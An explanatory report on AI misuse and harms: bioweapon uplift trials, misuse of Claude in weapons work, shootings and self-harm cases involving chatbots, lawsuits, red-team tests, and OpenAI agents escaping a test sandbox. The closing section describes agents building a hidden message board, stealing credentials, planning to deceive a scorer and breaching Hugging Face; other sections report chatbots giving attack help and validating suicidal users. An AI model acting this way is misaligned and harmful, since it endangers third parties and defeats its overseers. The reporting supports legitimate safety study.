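According to Hindustan Times, recent models working alone score between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about the same as teams of top human virologists. Trials with people take much longer to produce than knowledge tests like this one. *BioTIER* (2026), which describes a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, argues that uplift studies are too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace direct tests of models.

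Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial comparing the company's own model, Beam, with a competitor's, Kimi K3. Novices had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical biological weapon using only the model assigned to them, and Reflection scored the plans against 14 criteria. The Beam group had fewer plans that scored above zero than the Kimi K3 group, and its best score was lower.

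This suggests that releasing Beam would add little to the help already available from Kimi K3, although the small sample makes that uncertain. No group worked with the internet alone, so the trial does not rule out that Beam gives some uplift. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, but Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

Even with a clear result from such a trial, people could disagree about the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the Active Site trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. It is reasonable for the risk to rise less than the success rate, because an attacker would also need the intention, the materials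 and a way to avoid being caught, and a laboratory trial measures none of these.

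## Documented attempts to use AI for weapons and violence

The biology trials recruited volunteers who had no plan to hurt anyone. Evidence about people who might have such plans comes from AI companies' logs and, after an attack, from police and court files.

### Scientists whose research could serve a weapon

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also help someone make a biological weapon. Most had links to state or military institutions, and they hid their locations to get around Anthropic's restrictions on certain countries.

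| Subject | Help sought | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | A grant application for research on making the virus spread better and escape immunity | A safety classifier blocked the requests, but Claude later helped edit the project's research outputs |
| Bird flu adapted to mammals | Study planning, data analysis and writing | Two of Anthropic's weakest models helped over several weeks |
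| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A grant application for research on how the viruses disable immune defences | Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | A catalogue of toxins and software to design new ones | Claude helped, largely unimpeded |
| Bacterial and viral proteins | Computer-based redesign and progress reports | Claude helped, largely unimpeded |

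Claude gave some help in all five cases, though readers of the Associated Press story *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (WDBO) could easily think it had refused. Anthropic mostly intervened by closing accounts after Claude had already helped, and the operator of the service behind the chikungunya requests returned within days.

It is hard to say how much of this was misuse. Research on how a virus becomes more dangerous can help scientists recognise a natural outbreak early, and some venom toxins may lead to new painkillers. Anthropic considered the circumstances as well as the science. The chikungunya work was planned for a military institute, and the scientist redesigning bacterial and viral proteins told Claude to keep the proteins' identities vague in progress reports. But Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It banned the users in the last two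 cases for breaking its rules on location, which are much easier to apply than a rule about intent.

Anthropic judges that Claude mainly did clerical work on the bird flu project. Opus 5 clearly saved time on the orthopoxvirus application, though a scientist with access to a high-containment laboratory could presumably have written one without help. The classifiers did not block that request because the project aimed to weaken the virus. The classifiers are mainly meant to keep novices away from known weapons, but these users were experts, some of whom were working on new compounds. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biology help only to users it has vetted.

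Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not name the countries or institutions and withholds most of the biological details, so outsiders cannot check its judgements. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that AI companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

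### Missiles, drones and military software

Intent is clearer in the report's six conventional-weapons cases. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four groups used Claude to develop weapons or the software that controls them. The other two used it to buy goods for Russian government and defence customers and to gather intelligence on foreign energy weapons.

The group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile projects. It used Claude Code in place of software engineers, with one copy of Claude writing guidance software, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. Anthropic closed the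 group's accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that run without Claude.

A small freelance team in Russia developed software for a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Eight of the team's nine accounts had done only ordinary freelance work. A Chinese user built software for planning how to jam radar and suppress air defences, then changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. That user also ran a model on a private network, so a ban would not have ended their access to AI.

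The four groups that worked on weapons already had relevant expertise and hardware, so Claude seems to have done work they would otherwise have had to do themselves or hire people to do. That could still matter a great deal to a small group. Anthropic does not estimate how long the same work would have taken without Claude.

### Two bombings in 2025

On 1 January 2025, a US Army special forces soldier shot himself just before his Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven people suffered minor injuries. According to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025), police found that he had asked ChatGPT about commercial explosive products, ammunition and the law on fireworks. The Nightly's *Tesla Cybertruck bomber reportedly used generative AI including ChatGPT* reports that the local sheriff said this was the first US case he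 knew of in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a device.

ChatGPT may have saved the special forces soldier some searching, but nothing the police described suggests that he depended on it. Legal limits and product details are easy to find elsewhere, and he probably knew more about weapons than most people.

On 17 May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring others. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cites records showing that the bomber had used an AI chat application in January to research explosives, but it does not name the application.

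Prosecutors alleged that the bomber also had help from Daniel Park, who shared his extremist views. They said Park sent him about 180 pounds of a chemical used to make explosives and stayed at his house for two weeks, where the two ran experiments. Investigators also found handwritten notes about explosives at Park's home, according to the Kyabram Free Press. The chatbot was therefore not the only available source of technical information, and it could not supply the chemicals. Park died in custody while awaiting trial (McLaughlin, 2025, *Suspected Accomplice of Palm Springs Bomber Dies After Being Found Unresponsive*), so no court will test the case against him.

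Officials' accounts of the two bombings mention no advance warning from an AI company.

### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. The student charged with the attack has pleaded not guilty. Mother Jones obtained a year of his chat logs for *Inside a mass shooter's harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026). He sent ChatGPT more than 6,600 messages in that year.

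In the last three hours before the shooting, he asked ChatGPT eight questions about firearms and 11 about mass shootings, including how the public would react to one at his university. He also asked when the student union was busiest. It answered every question. He asked the last one, about operating his shotgun, roughly three minutes before the attack began.

The information by itself probably changed little about what the gunman could do, because none of it was secret. Manuals explain how guns work, and a student can see when a student union is busy. The shotgun also failed during the attack, and he used a pistol. The effect of a year of conversation, in which he repeatedly described loneliness, extremist views and suicidal thoughts, is harder to judge. ChatGPT responded with sympathy and suggested crisis lines, but it also kept answering questions about massacres. The whole history looks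 alarming, at least to a reader who knows how it ended, even though each question might look harmless on its own.

OpenAI says it identified the account after learning of the shooting. It has not said whether its automated systems had flagged the account earlier. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI was responsible, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI denies responsibility.

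### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI saw warning signs before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. In June 2025, its automated systems flagged a user's descriptions of gun violence. According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees reviewed the messages and some wanted to tell the police. The company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their standard for doing so, "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI banned the account. Its leaders knew by then that the Florida suspect had used ChatGPT.

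Eight months later, on 10 February 2026, the user killed her mother and brother at home, then five children and an educator at a secondary school, before killing herself. She had been using a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after police released her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reports that the shooter used the second account to discuss firearms and explosives and to generate stories about mass killings. ChatGPT refused some requests at first but later answered them. On the day of the attack, she asked about the timing of earlier school shootings. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) summarises a later Mother Jones article, which says ChatGPT praised an ammunition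 device she had 3D-printed and advised her on how to improve it.

That advice is more specific than anything described in the Florida case, and people with knowledge of the investigation told Mother Jones that she seemed to use some tactics she had discussed with ChatGPT. Canadian police have released few details about her weapons, so it is unclear whether the device played any part. Global News' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* cautions that the Mother Jones article does not describe its sources, but the magazine does say that its reporter reviewed material from the chat history and spoke to three unnamed people.

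Nobody can know whether a call from OpenAI to the police would have prevented the attack. Local police had already visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns from it. But Mother Jones reports that the first account contained discussion of an attack on a shopping mall, which might have made officers take the risk more seriously. DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police.

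In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI for failing to warn the police. Victims and their families have also filed more than three dozen lawsuits, alleging that ChatGPT deepened the attacker's fixation on violence. OpenAI denies the families' allegations.

### What a count of deaths can show

The organisation Tech Against Terrorism has counted more than 30 publicly known cases in which people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*. The list came up at a British public inquiry set up after the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024. The cases discussed there included the Las Vegas explosion and a stabbing by a 16-year-old in Finland.

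These deaths occurred in attacks where AI was used, but they might have happened without it. Brian Fishman, who works on risk policy at OpenAI, told the inquiry that the number of cases involving ChatGPT was unsurprising because so many people use it, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*. That is a fair point about the number of cases, but it does not show how well ChatGPT handled each one.

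Several professionals who assess threats of violence told Mother Jones for *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026) that high-risk cases involving chatbots were increasing, and that chatbots could speed up violent thinking and planning. One cautioned that such cases do not prove that the technology alone can cause violence, since attackers usually have several motives and influences. The professionals' observations come from confidential files, so outsiders cannot compare the people in them with similar people who did not use a chatbot.

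### Tests with users who state violent intent

Tests can at least show how chatbots respond when a user's intentions are obvious. In October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published results from tests of 162 models using 627 questions that an attacker might need answered. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that the organisation ranked 134 of the models and that only two, both from Anthropic, passed. Forty-one models, or 31% of those ranked, gave at least four answers that a terrorist could use without further information. Twenty-four gave a complete answer to a user who plainly said they were a terrorist and meant to cause mass harm.

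The worst results came from open-weight models whose safeguards third parties had removed. The share of models that fail shows that a determined person has many others to try if one refuses. It is a poor guide to how often real users get dangerous help, because a rarely downloaded copy counts as much as a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

Head Topics reports that ChatGPT refused 48% of Tech Against Terrorism's requests, compared with 80% for other models. A refusal rate is only a rough measure of danger, since a model can answer a request without including anything useful.

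In November and December 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten popular chatbots with 18 scenarios. The testers posed as 13-year-old boys planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings. Eight of the ten chatbots would help, and only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

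Claude did less well in May 2026, when the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested it alongside ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* reports that the office used two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on city power supplies. All four chatbots refused at first but provided attack plans within 12 hours. The testers' persistence may explain the difference from the earlier result. The companies say they have since improved their safeguards.

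All three tests measure whether a chatbot will answer, not how much uplift the answer gives.

### When companies tell the police

After the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI changed its rules for contacting the police and said the new rules would have led it to report the attacker's messages (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages*, 2026). It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). Head Topics describes the referrals as concerning credible and imminent attack planning, but OpenAI's own post has no breakdown of them (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). Nobody can tell whether the new rules work without knowing how many referrals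 involved a real threat and how many dangerous users OpenAI missed.

Such rules are hard to get right because very few users are planning an attack. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning one, and a screening system flags 90 of them along with one in every 10,000 other users. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of those flagged would be planning an attack. Human reviewers can remove many of the mistakes, but they still have to choose between sending police to some innocent people and missing some dangerous ones.

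Anthropic also reports users. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'* describes a case in which Anthropic's systems flagged an entry, and a human reviewer judged it a credible threat and told the police. The woman was charged with making a written threat. Florida's law covers threats sent or posted where another person may see them, so the case could depend on whether a private conversation with a chatbot qualifies. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts this as one of two Anthropic referrals within six weeks and complains that the company has published no threshold for making them.

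In October 2026, OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks, even where the information is available elsewhere online. The attacker in Tumbler Ridge and the suspect in Florida had both asked about earlier shootings on the day of the attacks. Teenagers will also get less practical information about weapons, even if they show no violent intent. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months.

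## How chatbots have contributed to self-harm

People who plan violence usually already want to hurt someone, so the evidence on weapons mostly concerns whether AI makes them more capable. People in a suicidal crisis are often undecided. A conversation can affect whether they want to act at all, which means that a chatbot could do more harm here than a search engine, and also more good. (Anyone who is having such thoughts can call or text 988 in the United States, and many other countries have similar crisis lines.)

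### How a conversation can raise the risk

Most obviously, a chatbot can endanger someone by giving them information that makes an attempt more likely or more dangerous. Much of this information may be available elsewhere, but a chatbot also answers follow-up questions.

Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. This is partly because developers train them on people's ratings of replies, and people often give higher ratings to replies that support what they already think. If a user writes that life is hopeless, an agreeable reply can make that belief seem reasonable. Fortune (2025) reports that seven lawsuits filed that November accuse OpenAI of releasing its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings about sycophancy.

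A chatbot can also isolate a user from other people, either by discouraging the user from confiding in them or by taking up time they would have spent together. Relatives who know about a crisis can stay with the person and get help. If the user has told only the chatbot, nobody can do this unless the company has a way to alert someone.

Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation goes on. In an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade in long ones. A plausible explanation is that each reply depends on the conversation so far, so after hundreds of messages in the same dark tone, the model may continue in that tone even if it recommended a crisis line at the start.

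Most of the evidence that these things have happened to real people comes from lawsuits.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for talking to AI characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The suit alleged that a relationship with a chatbot had caused him to withdraw from his family, and that the app did not respond adequately when he mentioned self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

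The defendants, who included Google and the company's two founders, argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech ruled out all the claims. They also argued that the app was not a product. That matters because US law can hold the maker of a defective product responsible even if the maker was not careless.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court dockets for an app company's website. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its defects, such as an alleged lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it. This may make it easier to sue over missing safety features than over what a chatbot wrote.

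At this stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a legal claim if they were true, so the ruling did not establish that the app had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and Garcia permanently withdrew the case on 15 October, so no court will decide whether it did. The settlement terms are not on the public docket. Three other family suits against the company ended the same way that month.

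Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy three days before Garcia withdrew her case. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, mentions significant revenue problems as well as the lawsuits, so the bankruptcy is weak evidence about the strength of the families' claims. In autumn 2025, the company had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

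### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they accuse the company of defective design, failure to warn users and negligence. Edelson (2026), the law firm representing the family, says GPT-4o made their son psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him harmful information. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the suit also alleges that OpenAI had technology to block conversations and used it for copyrighted material but not for self-harm.

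OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. In a November 2025 filing, it said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11 and that people he turned to had ignored him. The company argued that he had broken its terms of service, which prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer replied that the teenager had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to work.

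The earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused the death, but they do not rule out that it made the situation worse. The safeguards were also meant for users like a teenager with that history. The 100 referrals to help are evidence that some safeguards worked, though the referrals' effect would depend on the rest of the conversation. OpenAI says the complaint quotes the conversations selectively, but outsiders can't check this because the chat logs OpenAI submitted are under seal.

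In February 2026, a California court grouped the Raine case with eleven others so that one judge could manage them all. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a motion covering eight of them. Five of those eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and four allege that OpenAI broke a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

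The group had grown to 33 cases by December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, not a product, so Judge Ethan Schulman will face the same dispute that arose in the Garcia case. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there could be 50 or more suits and that the litigation could last years.

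### The newest claims against OpenAI

In one of the newer cases, a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon died in April 2026. His parents say he had no history of mental health problems and did not use ChatGPT excessively. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT steered him from questions about Stoic philosophy towards nihilism over three months, and that it alerted nobody after, 23 days before he died, he asked directly about ending his life.

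If the parents are right about his history, OpenAI could not easily repeat its argument from the Raine case about earlier risk. But families often don't know about a teenager's suicidal thoughts, and the public account of these conversations comes almost entirely from the family and its lawyers. The parents also say that a police investigation identified the conversations as a contributing factor.

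A federal judge ruled in April 2026 that the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself could pursue its own case against OpenAI alongside one brought for the mother. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that the judge treated the cause of the man's suicide as a separate question from the cause of his mother's death. The judge did not decide either question.

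Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the October suits mainly accuse the company of telling the public its products were safe when they were not. This may be easier for the states to prove than the cause of a death would be for a family, because the evidence is largely what OpenAI said and knew. According to Moen, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October.

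### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. Multiplying that by 52 would not give a yearly total, because many of the same people probably appear in more than one week.

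OpenAI calls its figures rough, The Decoder reports. Even a very accurate detector could produce a large error in a figure this small. For example, if 0.05% of users really had such conversations, and a detector found all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, the measured figure would be about 0.15%, three times the true one.

False alarms also make it hard to respond to individual users, as they do when companies screen for planned attacks. The table is based on two assumptions: 1.2 million of the 800 million users really have such conversations, and a detector finds 90% of those users, or 1.08 million.

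| Other users wrongly flagged | False alarms per week | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.99 million | 12% |
| 0.1% | 799,000 | 57% |
| 0.01% | 80,000 | 93% |

Even a correct flag means only that a person had such a conversation. If one in 1,000 of the 1.2 million people would attempt suicide that week, and the first row's detector also flagged 90% of that smaller group, about one in 8,400 of all the people it flagged would make an attempt.

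Whether false alarms are acceptable depends on the response they trigger. Showing someone a crisis line number unnecessarily does little harm, so a company can tolerate millions of such errors. A message to a teenager's parents is a more serious step, and a police visit could frighten or endanger someone who was never at risk. The Lebanese boy's mother says ChatGPT had 23 days to warn her. A rule that would have alerted her might also alert many parents whose children were in no danger, though a direct question about ending one's life is a stronger signal than most.

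### Tests of what chatbots answer

A RAND-led team tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with 30 questions about suicide. Before the test, 13 clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each one directly. According to PsyPost, the team put each question to each chatbot 100 times, then classified all 9,000 responses as direct or not direct. The US National Institute of Mental Health funded the study (AP, 2025).

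The chatbots never directly answered questions in the highest risk category, while ChatGPT and Claude answered the very-low-risk ones, according to HealthDay (2025). They were much less consistent on questions between those two levels. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that ChatGPT answered one high-risk question every time and that Claude also answered some high-risk questions. Gemini generally declined to answer even low-risk questions. Refusing these questions avoids giving dangerous details, but it may also turn away a worried parent or a student who wants statistics.

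The study is smaller than its 9,000 responses suggest. Asking the same question 100 times shows very precisely how a chatbot responds to it, but the study used only 30 questions, an average of six per risk category. It also asked each question separately, so it could not detect safeguards that weaken over a long conversation. And it measured only whether a chatbot gave information, though conversations can also do harm in other ways.

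The models tested are also old. 404 Media reports that the team ran the test in October 2024 and used GPT-4o mini to represent ChatGPT. The team accessed the models through cloud services for businesses, so the test probably didn't include any extra protections built into the consumer apps.

OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts while updating GPT-5 in October 2025, then tested the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. By its automated scoring, 91% of the updated model's responses were acceptable, up from 77% before the update. Clinicians who reviewed responses found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o (also reported by KTNV). OpenAI says the updated model was more than 95% reliable in long conversations.

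These results suggest a real improvement. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. But OpenAI also decided what counted as acceptable, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which makes the 91% score less impressive. If the Lebanese family's account is accurate, at least one serious failure also occurred after the update.

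For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate wrote 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs for fictional 13-year-olds to send to ChatGPT. It judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. The group, which later tested chatbots with fictional school shooters, campaigns against technology companies and scored the responses itself. The 53% figure also combines three different subjects. Still, strict scoring alone would not easily explain a rate that high.

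There is less evidence about chatbots in late 2026. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that in 2025 Character.AI's chatbots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce this in October 2026 and could not. The company had added safety measures by then, which may have worked, but a reporter's short test could easily miss a problem that appears only after weeks of use.

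### Evidence of benefit

In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, 30 (3%) said it had stopped them from attempting suicide (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024, *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*). The researchers had not asked about this, so other participants may have had the same experience without mentioning it.

But the survey could not include anyone who had died, and it covered only people who had used the app for at least a month, which probably left out many who disliked it. It also had no comparison group, and without the app some of the 30 might have called a friend or found another reason not to act. The same weaknesses make the lawsuits poor evidence of how often chatbots cause harm, so it would be inconsistent to accept one set of stories and dismiss the other.

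There is better evidence that a chatbot designed for therapy can reduce symptoms. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults to use the chatbot Therabot for four weeks or to go on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell more in the chatbot group. Researchers had trained Therabot for therapy and staff monitored its conversations, so the result does not show that a general-purpose chatbot would do the same. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, since people on it get no attention.

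### What could show an effect on deaths or attempts

OpenAI's 0.15% figure measures how many people bring suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. It does not measure whether the conversations helped them, harmed them or made no difference. The number of people who used a chatbot before they died does not establish an effect either. Worldwide, about nine in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at that rate, there would be about 72,000 deaths a year among them, or 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

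Researchers could compare people who attempted suicide with similar people who did not, and see which group used chatbots more. This would be fairly quick, but people already in crisis may turn to chatbots, so heavier use before an attempt could be a result of the crisis rather than a cause of the attempt. Comparing each person's use shortly before an attempt with their own use months earlier would account for stable differences between people, such as a long history of depression. It would not account for recent events, such as a bereavement, that led to both the chatbot use and the attempt.

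A randomised trial would solve this problem but would have to be enormous. If 14 in 100,000 people would otherwise die by suicide in a year, roughly the US rate, a trial would need about three million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase. Attempts are more common. If five in 1,000 people would otherwise attempt suicide in a year, about 86,000 people per group would be enough. It would also be unethical to assign people to a chatbot expected to harm them.

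A company could, however, randomise which users get a new safeguard first. Companies often release features gradually anyway, and ChatGPT has enough users for a trial of this size. If a random half of users received the safeguard a year before the rest, researchers could compare attempts and deaths in the two groups. They would need consent and a secure way to link accounts to hospital and death records, which would be difficult. It would also be wrong to delay a safeguard already known to save lives. The trial would measure the effect of that safeguard rather than of chatbots as a whole, but that is more useful to a company deciding what to change.

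Comparing users on either side of an age limit would be a cheaper way to look for an effect. When Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s, users just below 18 lost access while those just above it kept it. The two groups are otherwise very similar, so a difference in suicide attempts that appeared only after the ban would be fairly good evidence of an effect. But one app may have too few users close to 18 to show a difference, and some of the younger ones probably lied about their age or switched to another chatbot.

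## How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it, whereas the harm in the earlier cases began with a person, either an attacker or someone in crisis who turned to a chatbot. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

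OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave a separate account the same day. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Hugging Face had already published its own reconstruction. Few incidents are documented by the operator, the victim and outside investigators alike. The three accounts agree on nearly all the main events, but they agree less about why the agents did it.

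### Notes between agents in May

OpenAI's agents often need to install software while they work. OpenAI gave them a package store, an internal server that supplies copies of software, so that they could do this without internet access. The store ran Artifactory, a program made by JFrog. Many agents shared one login, which let them write files as well as read them.

On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on documents the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get to the internet through Artifactory and failed, but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent with a missing file wrote a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began to find such notes on 13 May and added their own, using the store as a message board.

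By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the message board. Others, which had some web access for their tasks, found six Hugging Face users' access tokens, which work much like passwords, exposed online. They used the tokens to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack, but agents were already using strangers' Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before it. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

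### The outage and the decision to continue

In June, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must write an exploit that retrieves a flag. On 26 June, agents working on these tasks found a new flaw in Artifactory and gave themselves administrator access.

A security monitor raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. This was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the attack, because staff knew two weeks before the break-in which test was responsible and much of what its agents were doing.

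The agents sent Artifactory so much traffic that it stopped working late on 4 July. Responders then found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had taken over the server. They took it offline, rebuilt it without the old messages, removed the shared login from new work and blocked the flaw. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

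OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or its significance, which helps explain the quick restart. Fixing the server might have been enough if an outsider or a single faulty program had caused the trouble. But the agents had learned to look for flaws and tell one another about them, and a patch could not change that. While the first board was in use, OpenAI also trained the research model that would lead the July attack. The company now concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

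### A new board and an imaginary check

Agents got back onto the internet within about a day of the restart. On 8 July they found a new way to leave messages in Artifactory, by creating folders whose names were the messages.

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded that the vulnerability it was supposed to use could not produce the flag, and had noticed many other agents using the same server, so it posted a request for ideas. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Within three hours of the request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

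By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, an average of nearly 60 per agent in five days. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% of them used the board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any ExploitGym task without exploiting anything. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. However, they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag and fail them if they had not used the intended vulnerability. They spent most of the next few days trying to deceive this scorer, although Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

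### Inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts records of other AI models attempting similar hacking tests, and the agents sought these to find out how the scorer worked. On 9 July they took over a cloud computer that a customer was renting from the company Modal, which gave them a more flexible base on the internet. The next morning, one agent found working Hugging Face account credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 of these credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two.

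| Time (UTC) | Access the agents gained |
|---|---|
| Morning of 10 July | Accounts of ordinary Hugging Face users |
| Early on 11 July | Confidential data from one of Hugging Face's live servers, including company credentials |
| Afternoon of 11 July | The ability to run commands on a live server |
| Evening of 11 July | Full control of a machine in the live system |
| Early on 12 July | Administrator-level access to a large group of machines |
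| Night of 12 to 13 July | The company's private network and source code |

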